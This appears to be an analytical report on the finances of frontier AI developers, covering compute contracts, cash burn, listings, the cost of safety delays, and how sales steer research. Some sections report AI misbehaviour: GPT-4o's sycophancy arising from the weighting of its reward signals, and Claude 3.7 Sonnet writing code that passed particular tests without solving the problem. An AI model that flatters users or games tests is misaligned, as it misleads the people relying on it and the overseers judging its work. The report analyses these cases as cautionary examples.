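| July 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Burn of $278 billion |
| Reported 1 December 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion | Not reported |

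*OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) compares the December figures, which come from The Information, with the Financial Times' reporting. OpenAI now expects to burn 80% more in 2026 than it did early in the year, but it has lowered its forecast for 2027, so the two-year total has risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion. The lower 2027 forecast assumes that revenue triples from about $35 billion to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled and costs stayed as planned, OpenAI would burn about $75 billion that year.

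### Suppliers that are also investors

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion, according to Mint's *Explained*. It has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity. In return, Anthropic rents Amazon's data centres, which makes Amazon its supplier as well as its investor, reseller and rival.

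Google has a similar mix of roles. Microsoft and Nvidia took on similar roles in November 2025, when Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. At the same time, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft's cloud service, some of it on Nvidia chips, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reported.

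If Nvidia invests in a developer that spends the money on Nvidia chips, Nvidia reports a sale and the developer reports a funding round, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Critics call this circular financing. The European Central Bank warned that such links make AI companies' debts harder to assess, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).

The suppliers' money covers only part of what Anthropic owes them. Even if Amazon invested and lent the full $48 billion in these agreements, that would be less than half of Anthropic's $110 billion minimum. Microsoft and Nvidia's $15 billion was half of the $30 billion contract. Circular deals may explain how Anthropic could sign such large contracts, but it has to find the rest of the money from customers and other investors.

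A delay that hurt Anthropic's sales enough could also raise its borrowing costs. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can cover lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom at 9% interest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add almost $1.7 billion a year in interest.

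The cloud companies can also limit how fast Anthropic grows. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that Anthropic has struggled to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly see it as a competitor. Anthropic has begun to lease its own data centres, and told investors that selling shares could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and lenders.

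### Anthropic's share sale and OpenAI's postponed listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised $81.3 billion. It raised another $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. About a quarter of the $107.3 billion total came from companies that supply Anthropic or its suppliers.

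At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue to staff and noteholders. The price opened at $111.50 and soon fell to around $99. On 25 November it touched $73.85 (CNA, *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*, 2026).

Lock-ups stop most existing holders from selling for up to 180 days, and stop the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% from selling for up to 365 days. Exceptions cover about 3.6 billion shares, and employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Many of the people who build and test Claude will therefore become free to sell most of their shares during 2027. They have a reason to want a high share price then, and releasing a model late could lower it. Outside shareholders cannot force Anthropic to release anything, because the founders control the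 vote, but a low share price makes it more expensive to pay staff in shares or raise more money.

OpenAI had planned to go public in autumn 2026 and filed confidential documents in June, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year. He cited what would be "required for safety and alignment" (Business Today, *2026 public debut*, 2026) and said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). Later that month he said OpenAI would not rush to list before it could "make confident safety decisions".

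A financial explanation had come out three months earlier. In June, three people involved in the discussions told the New York Times that Altman insisted on a $1 trillion valuation, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026). OpenAI's advisers thought the market was too unsettled for that. SpaceX's shares had dropped from a high of $202 to $153 within weeks of its listing, OpenAI was losing a lot of money, and ChatGPT had stalled at around 900 million users.

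The price had become less of an obstacle by September, when private investors approached OpenAI with offers at a $1.2 trillion valuation. Altman's explanation that the delay was for safety could therefore be true, although a few private investors may pay more than the stock market would. OpenAI was clearly considering a delay before he gave that reason, so the money probably mattered, but safety may have mattered too.

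A private company does not have to report to the public every quarter, which may make it easier to slow down. But OpenAI still needs investors, and as Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) points out, the stock market can offer much more money than private investors. In September, OpenAI started a private funding round to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By late October it had cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Xataka's *OpenAI va camino de gastar 45.000 millones de dólares este año* (2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, perhaps at a lower valuation.

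### What a delay would cost Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model but holds it back for more safety testing. It keeps selling its existing models and its research continues. The delay costs it whatever the new model would have earned beyond what customers go on paying for the old ones. A rough estimate needs several assumptions:

- Without the delay, Anthropic's revenue would stay at the third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion, or $5.65 billion a month.
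- The new model would bring in 80% of this, or $4.52 billion a month. This borrows Murthy Grandhi's figure for all models less than six months old and treats them as a single release.
- A month's delay moves the new model's sales back by a month.
- Some customers make do with the old models, and the others buy from a rival or spend less. The share of sales Anthropic loses is a guess: 10% if rivals release nothing better and 50% if one does.
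- The lost customers return as soon as the new model arrives.

The lost revenue is then the length of the delay in months × $4.52 billion × the share of sales lost.

| Share of the new model's sales lost | One-month delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.5 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 50% | $2.3 billion | $13.6 billion |
| 100%, an upper limit | $4.5 billion | $27.1 billion |

The first assumption makes these figures too low if sales are growing. If revenue doubled, every figure in the table would double too. The second assumption makes them too high, because Anthropic released several models in that period and would rarely have to delay them all.

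The last assumption is the weakest, because customers who have moved their work to a rival may not return quickly. If half of the lost spending did not return for another year, a six-month delay in the 50% case would cost $27.1 billion instead of $13.6 billion. Anthropic would save the reseller fees on lost sales, but it would save little on compute because it has already ordered the chips.

The payments due within 12 months average $5.8 billion a month, or $34.9 billion over six months. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it delays a model, so adding it to the table would exaggerate the cost of waiting. But Anthropic can't reduce these payments to make up for lost sales.

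If Anthropic instead stopped training new models, it would lose no sales at first. Training, research and internal use cost it about $2.2 billion a month if they still take about two-thirds of its compute. Anthropic could rent part of that compute to customers it has been turning away, so its sales might even rise. It would lose sales later, when the next model was late. A one-month pause that delayed the next model by a month would eventually cost about as much as a one-month delay in the table, minus anything Anthropic earned from the spare chips.

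Withdrawing the models already on sale would be far more expensive. Anthropic would lose all its revenue, about $5.7 billion in one month or $33.9 billion in six, while still paying for compute. The withdrawal would also break the routines that keep customers with Claude.

### Whether Anthropic can afford to wait

Anthropic could easily pay for a single delay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale raised this to about $239 billion before fees and later spending. That is 3.4 times the payments due within a year. Even a six-month delay costing the upper limit of $27.1 billion would use only about 11% of it.

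A lasting slowdown in sales would be harder to survive. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, and partner fees and marketing still took about 20% of it, Anthropic would have about $54 billion a year left. That would be about $15 billion less than the next year's $69.8 billion in payments, before paying any staff. To cover those payments, it would need revenue of about $87 billion a year. Its estimated run rate at the end of October was already close to that, at $80 billion, but the payments keep growing.

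Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. If compute stayed at 58% of revenue, its third-quarter share, Anthropic would need about $178 billion in annual revenue, more than two and a half times its third-quarter pace. It has warned investors that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to pay for it. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic can easily meet its commitments if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for its products levels off.

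So the contracts give Anthropic little reason to skip a month of safety testing on one model, but a strong reason to avoid anything that would hold back its growth for years. If all developers agreed to release models more slowly, Anthropic would lose fewer customers than if it slowed down alone, since none could leave for a better rival, but it would still owe the same payments under the contracts.

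OpenAI has less time. It held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026), enough for a little over two years at its 2026 rate of cash burn. Its operating loss that quarter was about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion. It could afford a delay of a few months, but it would probably have to explain the lost sales to new investors before long.

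### What would happen if funding fell

Investors became much more cautious about AI in late 2026. The Nasdaq fell 5.28% on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's debut, and seven of the largest American technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion of market value in about six weeks. The price of insurance against default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave reached record levels, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. CoreWeave rents out AI chips and has borrowed heavily, and the yield on its bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18%. At that rate, it would pay about $180 million a year in interest on every $1 billion it borrowed.

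Some of this had little to do with demand for AI. CNA also blamed new tariffs, higher inflation and American elections that made stricter regulation more likely. Chip rental prices measure demand more directly, and they had been rising. Between January and the autumn, rents went up 160% for Nvidia's H200 and 120% for its newer B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

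The market then weakened in November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays a finding by The Information that suppliers were cutting prices to clear unsold servers. One executive said that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30% to 40% in a few weeks. The head of another company had just agreed leases at up to 20% below October's average. At one event for trading chip contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

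These are a few people's accounts of a market where most contracts are private. The hourly price of a B200 fell only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, much less than its 31% drop in three weeks of June. In early December, World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reported that some AI companies were reselling compute they regretted leasing, while three firms that track rents had found them fairly stable. That could mean some companies had too many chips and others too few. But the article also cites data showing that total spending on AI had stalled because use had not grown enough to make up for lower prices. Stalled spending is a more serious threat to developers whose contracts assume rapid growth.

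If investors stopped providing money, OpenAI would have to change its plans before Anthropic did. By early December, OpenAI had raised only about $15 billion of its $20 billion round. The Financial Times reported in September that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March could run out in 2028. Without new money by then, OpenAI would have to cut its research or find far more revenue. Anthropic would depend less on investors at first, because its operations brought in about $2.6 billion more cash than they used in the third quarter. Google and Meta could keep funding their AI work from advertising profits.

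Losses could also spread through the suppliers' guarantees. In October, four financial firms agreed to finance a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and whatever the equipment sells for. If $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $13.75 billion. The guarantee is most likely to be needed when AI demand is weak, which is also when used AI chips sell for the least.

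A collapse would probably slow construction before it slowed research. The chips already in data centres would still work, and a developer with cash could rent them more cheaply. Anthropic recently took spare capacity from SpaceX, World Journal reports, presumably at a good price. But Anthropic could not get the same savings on its long contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so a rival that had ordered less might be able to train a similar model for less.

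Safety work could suffer even as development slowed, because a company that is running out of money has to raise sales quickly and cut whatever does not help. A company that chooses to pause can keep its staff and use the time for testing. New limits on data centres would affect companies differently if they also shrank or cancelled some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments, as World Journal suggests they could. The two companies would then have less computing power but also less to pay for.

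## What customers pay for, and how that steers research

Anthropic's compute contracts give it a strong reason to research whatever customers will buy next. Its best-selling product so far has been help with software. The Hindustan Times reported that much of Anthropic's growth in 2026 came from businesses that use Claude to write code and do office work. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that companies had spent about $4 billion that year on AI for programming, more than half of their spending on AI for specific departments.

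Claude Code began as an employee's side project at Anthropic. *Surprise coding breakthrough that made Anthropic into an AI juggernaut* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that so many of the company's engineers were using it that Amodei asked its inventor, Boris Cherny, whether he was forcing them to. Anthropic released it to the public in February 2025. It reached a revenue run rate of $1 billion within six months and $2.5 billion by February 2026. The later figure was about 13% of Anthropic's average run rate in the first quarter, not counting sales to companies such as Cursor that build Claude into their own programming tools.

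Rivals have competed for Anthropic's revenue. According to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, daily use of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, rose tenfold from early August 2026. Meta and Microsoft had been spending billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology, but have since pushed their staff towards their own tools.

### Why code suits reinforcement learning

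In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes a huge number of scores. Coding tasks are easy to score in bulk because a computer can run the model's code and check whether it works.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to fix the same bug, and 4 of them pass the tests. Each pass scores 1 and each failure scores 0, so the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, the training signal for an attempt is its score minus the average:

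- a passing attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and becomes more likely
- a failing attempt gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, and becomes less likely

If all 16 attempts pass, or all 16 fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing. The developer therefore needs a steady supply of tasks that the model can do some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. DeepSeek's R1 paper (2025) describes a method like this that also adjusts for how widely the scores vary. DeepSeek scored programming answers with a compiler and prepared tests, and maths answers against known results.

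A business plan can't be checked by running tests, as code can. A person or another model can grade it, but people are slow and expensive, and a model can be fooled. Code tests are also fallible. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reported that the model sometimes wrote code that passed the particular tests without solving the general problem.

It is hard to tell how much of the progress in programming came from customer demand and how much from code being easy to check. Mathematics is a rough comparison, because its answers are also easy to check but few customers pay for them. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind still reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so developers would probably have built good programming models even with weaker sales. Demand seems to have mattered more for the next steps,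 which were building tools that work for hours inside a company's own software and supplying the compute to run them for thousands of businesses.

### The same skill automates AI research

AI researchers spend much of their time writing code, running tests, adjusting settings and comparing results, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* explains. A tool that can find a fault in a bank's software, fix it and check the fix can do much the same for a failed training run. A developer that improves its best-selling product therefore improves its own research tools.

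Some of the work is harder to hand over to AI. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. But it notes that designing new algorithms seemed relatively safe from automation until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it.

Anthropic uses each Claude model to build the next one, a practice its prospectus calls "closing the loop". Claude already helps with experiments, training data, automated safety audits and code, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Anthropic says the loop has improved its "compute multipliers", advances that let it train and run models with fewer resources.

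Anthropic also gives up sales to use Claude itself. In April 2026, the value of that month's internal use at customer prices exceeded Anthropic's staff costs, excluding stock compensation, for the first time, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Running Claude costs Anthropic far less than customers pay for it.

According to the prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and the daily volume of code per engineer over the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Infobae notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or give the share of code that needed no human correction, and Anthropic concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The figures also serve as advertising for Claude Code. More code doesn't speed up research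 by the same amount, since researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide which ones are worth running.

### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February and 26% in August.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a model that misjudged how much Claude had contributed would distort the result. The share of work that Claude leads can also rise without Claude replacing anyone, for example if researchers start giving it small experiments that nobody would have had time for. And a quarter of the work may contain much more or much less than a quarter of the important ideas.

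Even an accurate figure for Claude's share of the work would not measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose a project has 100 equal steps, done one after another, and Claude does 26 of them instantly. The other 74 still take as long as before, so the project runs about 1.35 times as fast (100/74). The real gain could be smaller, because Claude's steps take time and compute, or larger, because Claude also helps with steps that people lead.

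### Anthropic's warning about acceleration

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met if a single model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. In the second case, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed progress up further.

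Anthropic changed what it told investors about this threshold within about two weeks. In its first public filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for its new Mythos 5.2 model, it said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the policy lets the company count progress it expects but has not yet seen.

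Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The filing does not say which future models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some outside evidence. Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff for it. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. They found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted their analysis of the bottlenecks.

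A doubling of progress is far less than a 45-fold increase in code, and it is hard to see from outside. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with the first Mythos model and otherwise little change in the trend. The acceleration becomes clear only once you include the models Anthropic had not released.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could also show rivals how to go faster. He may be right on both counts, but the redactions leave the public knowing least about the part of the business that most affects how soon AGI arrives.

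### Subscriptions and advertising

Consumers push research in a different direction. The Information reported in 2025 that about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for a subscription. OpenAI earns more from the rest if they subscribe or return often enough to see advertisements.

Altman said in 2024 that he thought of advertising as a last resort. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, for adults on the free version and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. The test began in February. OpenAI promised to label the advertisements and keep them separate from the answers, to keep conversations private from advertisers, and not to optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend in it.

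The last promise is the hardest to keep. Advertising revenue is roughly the number of conversations times the number of ads in each times the price per ad. Even if OpenAI never lets advertisers affect answers, it can still earn more by making people want to talk to ChatGPT more often. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the plan, argued in the New York Times that Facebook had also started with promises to its users, then eroded them under pressure from advertising. She did not claim that OpenAI had already broken its promises.

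Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay ad-free. Forgoing ads cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Anthropic already got most of its revenue from businesses.

### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

In April 2025, before ChatGPT carried any advertising, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI gave an account in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and a more detailed one in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

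OpenAI trained the model with several reward signals, which scored answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The weight given to each signal affected how the model behaved. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

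OpenAI didn't publish its weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, even though the individual ratings haven't changed.

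The update then did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares people given the new version with people using the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before, but none of the tests they used to decide whether to release a model measured it.

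OpenAI chose to trust the good numbers over a few people's unease and released the update, which reached all users on 25 April. It later called this the wrong decision. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas, and OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

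OpenAI said afterwards that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B tests looked good.

The episode shows that approval is a poor measure of usefulness. It does not prove that OpenAI wanted a flattering product, and the company withdrew the update within days. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), a paper from Anthropic, had already found that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Some customers also missed GPT-4o's warmth. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, so many users complained that the company soon brought the older model back for subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

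### When products compete with research

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Google's new Gemini 3 had impressed users, and he wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personal. According to The Information and the Wall Street Journal, he delayed work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse, and encouraged employees to move temporarily to the ChatGPT team.

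Most of the work he delayed was also commercial, so the memo alone is weak evidence that products displaced AGI research. But the Journal described a dispute inside OpenAI between people who wanted to make ChatGPT more popular and people who wanted to put research first. It reported that the memo called for "better use of user signals", eight months after such signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

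Serving customers can directly take chips from research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that the company had moved some of its research compute to serving users when ChatGPT's image generator became very popular in March 2025. Jerry Tworek, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 to pursue research that he said was hard to do there. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, responded to reports of such tensions by saying that long-term research still took most of OpenAI's compute. His claim fits Epoch AI's estimate for 2024, but "research" can include work on the next product as well as ideas that may take years to produce results.

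Sora, the video app OpenAI launched in September 2025, was a more obvious diversion. It had a feed of short AI-generated videos, much like a social network's. Altman told critics that OpenAI mostly needed money for AGI research, and that it was also nice to make people smile and earn something along the way. Sora used a lot of compute, and its early popularity faded. In March 2026 OpenAI said it would close the app, and its team turned to simulating the physical world for robotics. The same month Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, warned staff against "side quests" and told them to concentrate on programming and business customers, the Journal reported.

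So commercial pressure led OpenAI into video and then out of it. Moving from video to programming tools probably helped its pursuit of AGI more than Sora had, because those tools also speed up research. A consumer product can draw compute and staff away from AGI for months, but if it loses money, the company has a reason to close it.

### A laboratory with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, tried to avoid these pressures altogether. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company said its first product would be safe superintelligence, a safe AI far more capable than people, and that it would do nothing else until then. It said its business model would keep safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Investors put in about $3 billion over the next year, although the company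 had no product.

In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still planned to go straight for superintelligence, but that the plan might change because building it could take longer than he had hoped and because he saw value in people being able to use the best AI. He had also come to place more importance on releasing AI gradually. He said engineers had made aeroplanes and the Linux operating system safer by using them and fixing what failed, and he could think of no field that had improved safety mainly by thinking. He still liked being outside the daily competition for customers.

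Sutskever also argued that the $3 billion Safe Superintelligence had raised went further than it seemed, because larger companies had to spend so much on serving customers, sales staff and product features. That argument has since weakened, because Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion, almost twice as much, on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. By avoiding customers, Safe Superintelligence also went without the kind of sales revenue that now pays for most of Anthropic's research.

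### Whether selling teaches developers anything

The best argument that selling AI helps make it safer is that widespread use exposes rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who run 10,000 conversations have about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.99999^10,000), but it would happen about 100 times in 10 million real conversations. Users also try things that testers would not think of, and they noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, after OpenAI's evaluations had missed it.

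But the users a developer needs for this do not have to be customers. Anthropic's engineers showed that Claude Code was useful before it had any paying users. A laboratory could also give its model to a large group of outside testers and take longer to study what they found. It would have to pay for their compute, though, and volunteers may not give the model the long, tedious jobs that a business depends on.

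Paying customers do not always provide training data. Anthropic promises in its standard business terms not to train models on customers' content, but since 2025 it has been able to train on consumers' chats if they allow it. Anthropic may therefore learn more from its best-paying customers' complaints, cancellations and renewals than from the work they do with its models.

How much a developer learns from a sale depends on whether the customer can tell a good answer from a bad one. A company that buys AI-written code finds out the code is bad when the software breaks, and can switch to a rival. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job may give a thumbs-up to an encouraging answer and learn only months later that the advice was bad, after the developer has used that thumbs-up in training.

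## How much commercial money speeds up progress

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. AI would still have improved if the two companies had spent less, because chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods. Estimating what the money adds requires separating its effect from the effects of cheaper chips and better methods.

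### Money, chips and algorithms

Researchers combine the causes in a measure called effective compute. As Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a better training method lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed, a developer that keeps all its chips in effect has twice as many. So:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

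physical compute = spending × computing per dollar

The growth rates of these quantities multiply, and logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5× a year. The remaining factor, 5 ÷ 3.5 or about 1.43× a year, comes from more computing per dollar. It is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate for chips, 1.49× a year since 2023. In natural logarithms:

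ln 5 = ln 3.5 + ln 1.43, or 1.61 = 1.25 + 0.36

Spending therefore accounts for about 78% of the growth in physical compute. Its share of the growth in effective compute is smaller and much less certain, because nobody knows how fast algorithms improve. Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2× and 50×. An often-cited paper he co-wrote in 2024 estimated 3×.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share due to spending |
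|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 54% |
| 3× | 15× | 46% |
| 10× | 50× | 32% |
| 50× | 250× | 23% |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets about 1.6× a year when he holds the training data and model size fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gets 16× to 60× by measuring how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Followers can reach that level with less compute by distilling the leader's models, so the higher figure is a better measure of how fast rivals catch up than of how fast the leader advances.

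Benchmark scores give a rough check on how fast algorithms are improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the index rises about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). If so, a 14-point rise requires about 8.6 times as much effective compute. Since physical compute grew 5×, algorithms contributed only about 1.7×, which is near the bottom of Ho's range.

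But the 5× trend may be too high for recent models. Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, better methods and data must account for more of the improvement.

### Why better algorithms also cost money

The table counts only the chips that train models as a benefit of spending. But most of OpenAI's research compute has gone to experiments, and a company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. To test an idea, researchers have to train a model with it and another without it, often at several sizes, because some ideas help large models much more than small ones.

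This dependence on size could explain much of what looks like algorithmic progress. Earlier research had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues) tested the period's main inventions on small models, where they accounted for less than 10× of that gain. Other inventions from the literature added less than another 10×. Much of the rest came from methods that save more compute as models get larger.

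The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the main example. Ho reports that in small experiments using 10¹⁵ calculations, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the design it replaced. With 30 times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient. A university could have invented the transformer, but only a developer that could afford very large models would get most of the benefit.

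Ho isn't fully convinced, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ calculations and the researchers extended the result to models 100,000 times larger. He thinks better training data explains a good part of the progress, but he notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

### What a slowdown in spending would do

Spending can't keep growing this fast forever. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, use savings or slow down.

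*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months.

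Their model assumes that the time horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithms improve through experiments. Over time, the two growth rates settle into a fixed ratio:

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a company's compute, everything that drives the time horizon grows in proportion to that compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

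For example, a horizon of one hour has to double about 7.4 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. That takes 4.3 years if it doubles every seven months, but 8.6 years if the growth rate halves.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 projections, in which the growth of its compute slows from about 2028. They forecast that a model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

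The researchers found a roughly steady link between training compute and time horizon in two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, although they don't consider two families decisive. Adding human researchers to their model of AI progress made little difference, since halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. When they assumed that each increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

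The forecast's biggest assumption is that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out automated researchers making software improve ever faster on the same chips. The index of capabilities also began rising faster in 2024 without a similar jump in the growth of training compute, so the two don't always move in proportion. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons only "somewhat", because companies will partly make up for the shortage by investing more in algorithms.

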